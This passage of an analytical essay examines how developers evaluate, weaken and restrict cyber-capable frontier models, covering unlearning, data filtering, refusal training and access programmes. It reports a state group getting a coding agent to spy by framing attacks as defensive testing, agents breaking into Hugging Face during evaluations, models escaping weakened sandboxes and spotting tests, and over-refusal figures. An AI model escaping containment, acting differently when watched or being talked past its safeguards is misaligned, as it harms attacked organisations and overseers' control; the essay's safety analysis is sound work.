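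OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before launch, but it is less clear whether its framework required this. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework's April 2025 update for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Voluntary tests are still useful, but a developer in a hurry can skip them.

In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was evaluating models and their safeguards at three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requiring a safety review before a model could advance. This process would work well for a cyber variant only if OpenAI started the variant again at the research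 stage instead of relying on the parent model's approval.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to covered models that the company deploys externally, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. A variant used only by OpenAI's own staff and agents might therefore not be assessed under that framework.

OpenAI tested whether Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, could find and exploit flaws in well-defended real software. Sol did not reach the Critical level, and OpenAI extended that conclusion to the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they were weaker on other hacking tests. This reasoning is sound for weaker models, but it can't clear a cyber variant, because its developer has trained it specifically to be stronger at hacking than the model that passed.

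Developers remove some of a general model's restraints when they rate it, but often not all of them. OpenAI let AISI test Sol with the cyber filters off so that AISI could measure the model's underlying capability, but switching off filters doesn't remove trained refusals. For Sol's biology tests, OpenAI also gave the non-profit SecureBio a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer refusals. OpenAI described no equivalent for the hacking tests run by outside evaluators.

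That omission may not have mattered much on ordinary benchmarks, where models rarely refuse. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI tested the released version of o3 because that version refused only 0.7% of the time. But Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's direct requests for advanced attack work, so testers who relied on such requests would have learned very little about its skill.

The larger gap in testing is fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as far as it could before rating it, because anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. The GPT-5.6 system card lists prompting and scaffolding among the methods OpenAI tried, and fine-tuning among those that might bring out more capability. Testing without fine-tuning is defensible for a closed model that customers can't retrain. But if the developer plans to train the model further for security work, it has to test what that training would do.

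### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to make a cyber variant of a general model that falls just short of Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because OpenAI described where it fell short. Sol could search hardened software for days and sometimes gained limited control over a program's memory, but it never completed a full exploit chain. Its main weakness was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something more useful. Training a model to build exploit chains would target that weakness, so the general model's failure to complete one would offer little reassurance about the variant.

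The developer first needs to measure the parent model properly. Suppose it chooses 20 hardened programs and decides in advance that full exploits against three of them will count as Critical. It trains a second version of the parent not to refuse, then gives each version 15 attempts per program. Each version fails all 300 of its attempts.

This is good evidence, but not proof. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n failures in a row is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 14% after 20 failures and about 1% after 300. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

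The developer then runs a small trial of the security training in an isolated environment. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on 300 exploit tasks and another on 1,000, leaving whole types of software out of the training to use as a test. It gives every version the same token budget. Suppose the first copy fully exploits one of the 20 programs and the second exploits two. Neither reaches the threshold, but the copy with more training exploited more programs, and the planned variant will train on 5,000 tasks.

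The developer should now assume that the full variant will be Critical and put the stricter safeguards in place before training it. The version without refusals solved nothing, so the gain appears to come from added skill rather than from removing refusals. Customers who can only prompt the parent probably can't draw out that skill. Someone who stole the parent's parameters could do so by repeating the same modest training, so the developer should protect them almost as carefully as the variant's.

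During the full training run, the developer tests regular checkpoints and pauses if one crosses the threshold. It then compares the finished variant with the version of the parent that doesn't refuse. As part of this comparison, the developer should test whether the variant stays within its permitted targets, stops when it lacks permission and behaves normally on subjects unrelated to security. Outside evaluators should receive the checkpoint that the developer intends to release, and any further training should be followed by more tests.

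These tests are risky because they require building a more dangerous model and running it with fewer restraints. The incidents at Hugging Face, AISI and Irregular all began in evaluations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, and it regularly has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. Developers shouldn't make the full variant if they can't contain the trial version.

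Outsiders also need enough detail to check the decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published only a short account of its assessment and promised a system card later. Customers could therefore use the model before outside researchers could see how close it had come to the Critical threshold.

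## Can hacking skill be taken out of a general model?

A developer whose general model comes close to a dangerous threshold could try to make the model worse at hacking before release. If hacking mostly uses the same abilities as ordinary programming, this will also damage the programming work customers pay for. The developer may be able to avoid that damage if hacking relies on a separate body of security knowledge, by removing only that knowledge. No developer appears to have shown that a frontier model can lose most of its hacking skill and remain a first-rate programmer.

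### What each method changes

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training text, so the model never learns from it. The developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and may have to retrain the model to correct a mistake.

Unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer collects a "forget" set of unwanted text and a "retain" set of text the model should still handle well. In the simplest version, further training minimises

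L_retain − λ · L_forget,

where each L is the model's average error on one of the sets and λ is a positive number that controls how hard the training pushes. The model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text while staying good at the rest. A newer method, circuit breaking, instead scrambles the internal activity that the unwanted text produces.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model keeps most of its hacking skill. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to stop refusing, for example, the model was no less capable.

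System-level safeguards leave the model itself unchanged. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its restricted Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 automatically passes certain security requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could trigger 78.8% of the known flaws in CyberGym when its own safeguards were off, so Axios' statement that it can't complete these requests is too strong as a general claim.

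### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but did not explain the method or say how large the effect was. gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* describes the capabilities as "deliberately constrained", which implies more success than Anthropic claimed.

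The table gives scores without safeguards. The Opus 4.6 figures come from gentic.news and the blog thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known flaws | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox: full working exploits | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Programming improved considerably with the same upgrade. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* reports that the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 80.8% for Opus 4.6 to 87.6% for Opus 4.7. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 53.4% to 64.3%, according to gentic.news.

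A successful attempt would produce better programming without better hacking, but these two hacking tests are weak evidence of success. Opus 4.6 produced almost no full Firefox exploits, so its score had little room to fall. At 250 attempts per model, the scores correspond to two successes for Opus 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7. The 0.7-point drop on CyberGym is smaller than the difference chance would typically produce. There may have been no drop, because *Section 3*, an annotated copy of part of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a score of only 67%. If that is the right baseline, Opus 4.7 improved by about six points.

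Other results suggest that Opus 4.7 became better at some parts of hacking. In the Firefox test, a model gets partial credit for gaining limited control of the program. thezvi reports that Opus 4.6 did this in 22.8% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 45.2%. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7 (35.2%, including full exploits), which is still a clear improvement. Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of their smart contracts.

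Opus 4.7 might have improved much more if Anthropic hadn't intervened. Finding out would require comparing the model with a version trained the same way but without the intervention, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

The attempt also did not start a lasting decline. Anthropic's cyber evaluation of the next model, Opus 4.8, mentions no further effort to reduce the skill, and Opus 4.8 produced about seven times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.7. That jump could mean that Anthropic had stopped holding the skill back, or simply that the model was better. The two models were about equal on a test of finding new flaws without hints and developing them into attacks, though Opus 4.7 got further on three targets than Opus 4.8 got on any.

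In July, Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and that the model's hacking skill probably came from general improvements. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, AISI judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside them. Opus 5 also found flaws about as well as Mythos but exploited far fewer of them. The two skills are therefore partly separable, which makes exploit writing the more promising one to remove.

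Anthropic's safeguards had a much clearer effect than its training experiment. They use probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and by default block exploit development but not ordinary searches for vulnerabilities. With the safeguards on, the CyberGym score fell to 7.1% for Opus 4.7 and 1.0% for Opus 4.8, and neither model scored any points on the Firefox test.

### The strongest result comes from biology

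In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving material out of the training text produces a more lasting gap in a model's knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they left out text related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. In the stricter version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pre-training text. In a milder version, a small language model also checked the documents flagged in the final phase of training and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

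O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of dual-use biology with multiple-choice questions. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, although guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

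The filtered models still lacked much of the knowledge after the team fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. Earlier protections had usually failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company adapting such a model to its own business could remove the protection by accident.

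Filtered models could still use information they were given, and they did well when the question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained them to act as agents. Answering a biology question is also much easier than making a weapon. Still, this is good evidence that a developer can keep a body of factual knowledge out of a model with little downside.

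### Why hacking may be harder to filter

Much of what an attacker needs to know is also needed for ordinary software maintenance. A useful bug report explains how to make a program fail, and the fix shows where the fault was. Such documents give a model many examples of how software breaks, but a filter that removed them would also take away material a programming model needs.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) shows that the change from defence to attack can be gradual. It divides each of 430 tasks into three stages: explaining a flaw, demonstrating it and exploiting it. Only the last stage produces something like unauthorised access, but it builds on the other two. Public code collections also use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so filtering by these labels is unreliable.

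The same overlap appears in finished security tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of 113 systems had offensive or dual-use capabilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need agents with offensive skill. If so, removing that skill from every model would be a mistake. The paper concedes that restricting such agents to responsible users would be a major challenge.

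Filtering smaller pieces of text could reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents throws away useful text. A token-level filter could in principle cut a few lines of attack code from a long bug report and keep the rest, though the developer would still have to decide which lines to cut.

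Filtering mistakes also matter more when the training set is very large. If 1% of a set of 20 trillion tokens concerns security and a filter misses 5% of that, about 10 billion tokens get through, which is more security text than Cisco used to turn a general model into Foundation-Sec-8B. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of missed material could create a dangerous capability.

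A hacking agent also normally works under conditions much like the biology test with the abstract supplied. It has the target's source code and a terminal, and may be able to look up documentation. Not knowing a fact is less of an obstacle if the model can read it during the task. The model could work out other facts by running the program and seeing what happens, which is much harder to do with a biological virus.

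If the shared-skills explanation is right, later reinforcement learning on hard programming tasks could restore much of the skill too. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of filtering last through that kind of training.

Filtering might still work, because a model could be an excellent programmer without ever learning the specialised knowledge behind exploit writing. Researchers could test this by training two small programming models, one of them on data without exploit write-ups, then giving both the same reinforcement learning and comparing them on simple capture-the-flag tasks. The result might not hold for a frontier model, but it would be much more relevant than another test of biology knowledge.

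### Attempts to unlearn security knowledge

Unlearning experiments have tested hacking more directly, and their results conflict. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that one cybersecurity forget set, CTFTime, caused a large drop in a model's general abilities. But forget sets written by a language model worked about as well as expert-made ones across three subjects, so the damage may have come from the text chosen for CTFTime.

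*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive security, with minimal effect on general knowledge and harmless computing questions. This suggests that some security knowledge can be separated from the rest of what a model knows. But the test consisted only of questions, so it doesn't show that the model would be worse at exploiting a program it could inspect and run.

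*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) found practical evidence that harmless and hazardous security knowledge overlap. Its method puts a marker before hazardous passages instead of deleting them. For biology, general text was enough to protect the model's other knowledge. For security, the researchers also had to include 4,173 documents from the same field, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous material and the model otherwise tended to refuse too much.

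A model that has forgotten a particular exploit may still be able to write another one, because removing specific code from a model does not necessarily remove its ability to write code. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), for example, claims to remove the influence of problematic code, such as copyrighted programs, while preserving a model's programming ability.

To make removal easier, Shilov and colleagues trained models so that what they learned about a chosen subject was confined to a reserved group of parameters, which the developer could then switch off. This worked better than data filtering when some of the text was mislabelled. Undoing the removal took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as undoing a common unlearning method. They tested the method by removing knowledge of a language from one model and of biology from another, so it is still unclear whether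 it could separate the skill of attacking software from that of repairing it.

### Refusal training as a partial remedy

A developer that can't remove the skill can still train the model not to use it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but released it anyway, relying partly on refusals. It also trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This approach depends on OpenAI being able to distinguish attackers from defenders.

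Refusals also make a model somewhat less useful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests across many subjects but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning for safety had increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later training stage partly reversed both changes. Using a larger model for the safety training nearly halved unnecessary refusals but slightly worsened the handling of harmful requests, so the loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve.

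Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the request reaches it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a study in which models often refused offensive tasks when asked directly but completed them as part of an agent system. Such a system may divide the work into steps that each look harmless, or describe the work as authorised testing.

Refusal training is particularly weak protection for a model like Beam, because anyone who downloads it can train it further. Reflection AI says it filtered personal data and sexual content from the pre-training text, but is leaving filters for specific harms to future models. It also trained Beam extensively on software engineering and command-line work. Someone who removed the refusals would therefore have a model with much of the general skill needed for hacking, and Reflection AI could not recall the copies.

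## How much does restricting access reduce the risk?

No developer appears to have removed most of the hacking skill from a frontier model without making it much less useful to programmers, so developers rely heavily on controlling who can use their strongest models. Restricting access achieves little if attackers can use a free model that is nearly as good, and free models improve every few months.

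### Who can use which models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet defenders and give the ones they approve more than they sell to the public.

| Programme | What members get | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic, from April 2026) | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Selected organisations, about 50 at first |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, expanded October 2026) | Mythos 5.1 and later models, with fewer blocks | Verified security teams, in three tiers |
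| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | General models without the system-level safeguards | Approved people and organisations doing defensive work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Cyber variants, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved people and organisations doing advanced research or simulated attacks |
| Fairwind (Google, from September 2026) | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, later also Gemini 4 Argon | Governments, essential services and other vetted partners |

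Anthropic first gave access to companies that maintain software much of the internet depends on, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). None of them was Indian. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the Indian trade association Nasscom reportedly complained to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used worldwide. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. In October, it let security teams apply for whichever of three tiers suited their work, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them, Specialized Access.

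OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations. It also told individual members to adopt hardware security keys from September, which makes an approved account harder to steal.

Google gives priority to governments, essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and large technology platforms. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners at launch. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google runs background checks on applicants, limits use to their internal security teams and forbids them to share or resell access.

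A developer can also limit what customers do with a model by offering it only through a particular product. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the Cyber Verification Program, but only through Claude Security, a tool that scans code and tracks repairs. These customers can use the model to find flaws, but the tool gives them much less opportunity to direct it at someone else's network.

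### Withholding a whole general model

From April to June 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. This is the strictest option, and it doesn't depend on a filter recognising a malicious request. It also blocks the most legitimate use, because nobody outside the programme can use the model, even for work unrelated to security.

Restricting access also prevents competitors who can't query the model from distilling it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, the US National Security Agency and two other American agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling US frontier models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026).

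But one developer can't keep a capability rare if others are about to reach it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and was somewhat weaker, but it could also finish AISI's 32-step network attack. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

How much restricting access reduces the risk depends partly on whether the skill was emergent. If Mythos Preview became good at hacking because it became better at programming and reasoning, as Anthropic says, every developer that improves its model's programming is moving towards the same skill, even if unintentionally. Withholding the first such model would then only delay the spread of the skill. A deliberately trained capability could stay rare for longer, because other developers would have to decide to train for it. But it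 would stay rare only if companies held back, and OpenAI has released four cyber variants in a year. Publicly announcing that the training works also gives competitors a reason to try it.

### Selling the model with safeguards

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. Less than three weeks later, it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, or it may have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and this is a general weakness of restrictions that the seller alone designs, tests and lifts.

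This option lets ordinary customers use nearly all of the model's abilities. The model keeps its hacking skills, and a filter restricts access to them. The filter can fail by letting an attacker through or by blocking a defender. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, although Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right and the requests were similar, most of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

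The best evidence that attackers can get past safeguards dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group got the model to cooperate by presenting the attack as defensive testing, then left it an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, partly because some of the model's results were made up and people had to check them. Safeguards have improved since then, but it is still hard to stop attackers from passing off an attack as authorised work, because the two look so similar.

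Vetting helps with this problem. A developer that has checked who a customer is needs to infer less from the wording of each request, and it can close the account if the customer lied.

### Withholding only the cyber variant

OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, but it already sells the parent model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public with safeguards. The restriction therefore withholds only the variant's lower refusal rate and any extra skill from its training. The extra skill is modest, so most of the protection comes from withholding a model that refuses less often.

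An attacker who can't use the restricted variant can still get help from other models, most obviously by downloading an open-weight model and training away its refusals. The benefit of the restriction is therefore roughly the difference in hacking skill between the restricted variant and the best open-weight model.

The difference between restricted and open-weight models may be small for some kinds of attack. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the testing company Vals ran models on two simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's most advanced restricted cyber model completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model. The models followed multi-step instructions, though, so the test probably required less planning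 than a real intrusion, and a stronger model should have its largest advantage in planning.

Withholding the cyber-specialised variant makes little difference to most customers. A company that only wants its code reviewed can use the parent model and may never notice the difference. The restriction does hinder penetration testers and exploit researchers who can't get approval, since the parent refuses much of their work. On balance it is sensible because it affects few customers, but it probably won't reduce the risk much, since the danger comes mostly from the parent.

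### How much time does withholding gain?

The most important delay is the time an open-weight model takes to reach the same skill, because no developer can filter, monitor or recall its copies. In mid-2026, AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It based the estimate on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

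The figure is a rough estimate. Only eight of the 70 narrow tasks were at expert level, and AISI regards the comparison on networks as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks. The choice of model also matters. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

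The more serious problem is that AISI matched open models to closed ones from before the jump of April 2026. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, none would have matched Mythos Preview until 11 to 14 months after its release, or about March to June 2027.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, seemed to fit that slower schedule. CAISI and AISI tested it together and compared it with closed models whose filters were off:

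| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws leading to full code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Unlike Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. CAISI took this as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. But an open-weight model still scored zero in July on writing complete exploits, the skill that had most worried Anthropic.

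On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. The first strong evidence of such a model came well before that, after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview produced them in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

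By that measure, withholding Mythos Preview gained about four months. However, that conclusion rests on one benchmark, which is narrow because it covers only Chrome's V8 engine. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's broader index. If those months are counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 was overall closer to the models of January or February than to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, though its own forecast had been less alarming than its test result.

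Whether the forecast was right also depends on what "available" means. Anyone could buy a filtered model of that class in June. An unfiltered model that matched that class on at least one kind of exploit became available in August, but there may not yet be one that matches it on every kind.

Open models came out ahead in later tests by security companies, but these tests are weaker evidence about frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security compared seven models on purpose-built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than GPT-5.6 Sol or any other model tested. All the models worked inside A Security's four-agent system, which gave each of them the same 100 leads. Such a system does much of the planning, so it narrows the differences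 between models. The test also included none of the restricted models.

GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in one skill, but a newer closed model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared within weeks and got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the time each restriction gains. Four is more likely for a single well-defined skill, and seven or more for long attacks that need many skills.

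In June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, also warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* presented this as a prediction that the capabilities of restricted models would become publicly available within the year despite companies' efforts to limit access. The statement itself is vaguer, as it doesn't name any model, mention specialised models or take a position on access limits. Its advice is to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, strengthen login security and practise responding to a breach.

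### What can defenders fix in that time?

A few months' delay is useful only if defenders repair flaws during it. Suppose they fix a fraction r of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, the share they have closed is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Fixed each month | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 59% | 79% | 93% |

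If repairs close 10% of the remaining flaws each month, about a third are gone after four months and about half after seven. At 20% a month, more flaws are closed in four months than the slower rate closes in seven. If these rates are anywhere near right, faster repairs help more than another three months of secrecy.

The reported rates are fairly close to the middle row. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic didn't report how long, on average, maintainers had known about the flaws. The monthly patch rate was 14% if the average was one month, or about 7% if it was two.

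But those were only the flaws that Anthropic had reported. It had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported, and including them lowers the patched share to under 6%. Mythos Preview had flagged thousands more that no person had checked. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to understand why.

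Anthropic gave three explanations: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before disclosure, some fixes appear without an announcement, and volunteers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also said a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure unless most reports were very recent or the average excludes flaws not yet patched. The figures date from six weeks into the project, so the later record may be much better.

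Large companies can fix vulnerabilities faster because they repair their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft's monthly update contained 78 fixes in March, below the twelve-month average of 93 (Action1, *Patch Tuesday March 2026*, 2026), and 570 in July (Bicer, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*, 2026). Neither source isolates how much of the increase came from AI, let alone from restricted models.

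The simple formula is too optimistic in two other ways. It counts a flaw as closed once a fix exists, but users remain exposed until they install the fix. A published fix can even help attackers by showing them where to look. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

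The formula also assumes that defenders know about every flaw an attacker will find. If their model has found only half of the flaws that a later open-weight model will find, fixing 10% of the remaining known flaws each month closes 26% of the total in seven months, instead of 52%. Developers also keep adding new code with new flaws.

### The case against restriction

Jaya Baloo argues that access limits hurt defenders more than attackers (*Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Help Net Security). She is chief operating officer and chief information security officer of AISLE, whose security system runs on other companies' models. AISLE would therefore gain from wider access, and also if customers decided they didn't need Mythos.

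She mainly argues that security work can't be divided into attack and defence, because a defender has to know what an attacker could do with each flaw to decide which to fix first. She compares the limits to the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mostly delayed defenders. She thinks defenders are short of people, time and tools while attackers rarely worry about budgets or procurement rules, and that policymakers wrongly assume the two sides start from similar positions. Small firms and public bodies can't make up for a restriction by hiring more people, as large companies can, and much of the software that everyone relies on comes from very small teams.

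The point about small teams is the most convincing. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, most of them presumably able to afford security experts, and Indian companies had to lobby to be included. Anthropic partly responded in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to Mythos 5 and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

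The comparison with encryption is weaker because encryption mainly protects its user, whereas a working exploit is useful to whoever holds it, so letting it spread does much more harm. Baloo's claim that attackers have few constraints fits governments and rich criminal gangs, but not the less skilled attackers whom restrictions are meant to stop. She herself calls the spread of skill to such people the strongest argument for restricting access, and accepts that access controls can raise attackers' costs and delay them.

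Wider access probably wouldn't relieve the small teams she worries about either. She notes that maintainers are overwhelmed by AI-generated reports and that curl's maintainer was taking a month off from reviewing them. If more people had a model that was better at finding flaws, maintainers would get more reports. These teams need help checking reports and fixing flaws, and publicly available models can already do some of that. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the ordinary Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code.

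Defenders without access to Mythos 5.2 are also at a real but limited disadvantage, provided that the safeguards on the models they can use let them search for flaws at all. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's test, while Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%.

Baloo suggests asking whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers. The answer changes over time. Just after a large jump in skill, defenders have a long list of flaws to fix and attackers lack a comparable model, so a few months of restriction protect a great deal. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers have the skill anyway, and the restriction only hurts defenders still outside the programme. Developers should therefore loosen restrictions as the alternatives improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have broadly done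 this, but neither has published a rule for when it will loosen access.

Adding members to a programme raises the chance that an attacker gets access through one of them. If each member has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such breach in a given year is about 5% with 50 members and 48% with 650. A developer can shut down a misused account, whereas it can't recall a downloaded model. But a programme with many hundreds of members can't count on all of them being careful, so it has to rely more on monitoring.

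Access limits also don't reduce the risk from models that a developer runs itself. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face without any customer's involvement. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk lies in how organisations contain and deploy capable models, which rules about public release largely don't address. Training can help reduce this risk. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 identified its situation as a possible test more often than earlier Claude models did, so it may behave worse in real use.

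### Do the laws reach small specialists?

Access programmes are voluntary and cover only models that a company keeps on its own servers, so they don't cover Foundation-Sec-8B, which anyone can download. A law could in principle cover such models, but whether the main AI laws apply to a model depends largely on how general it is and how much computing power was used to train it.

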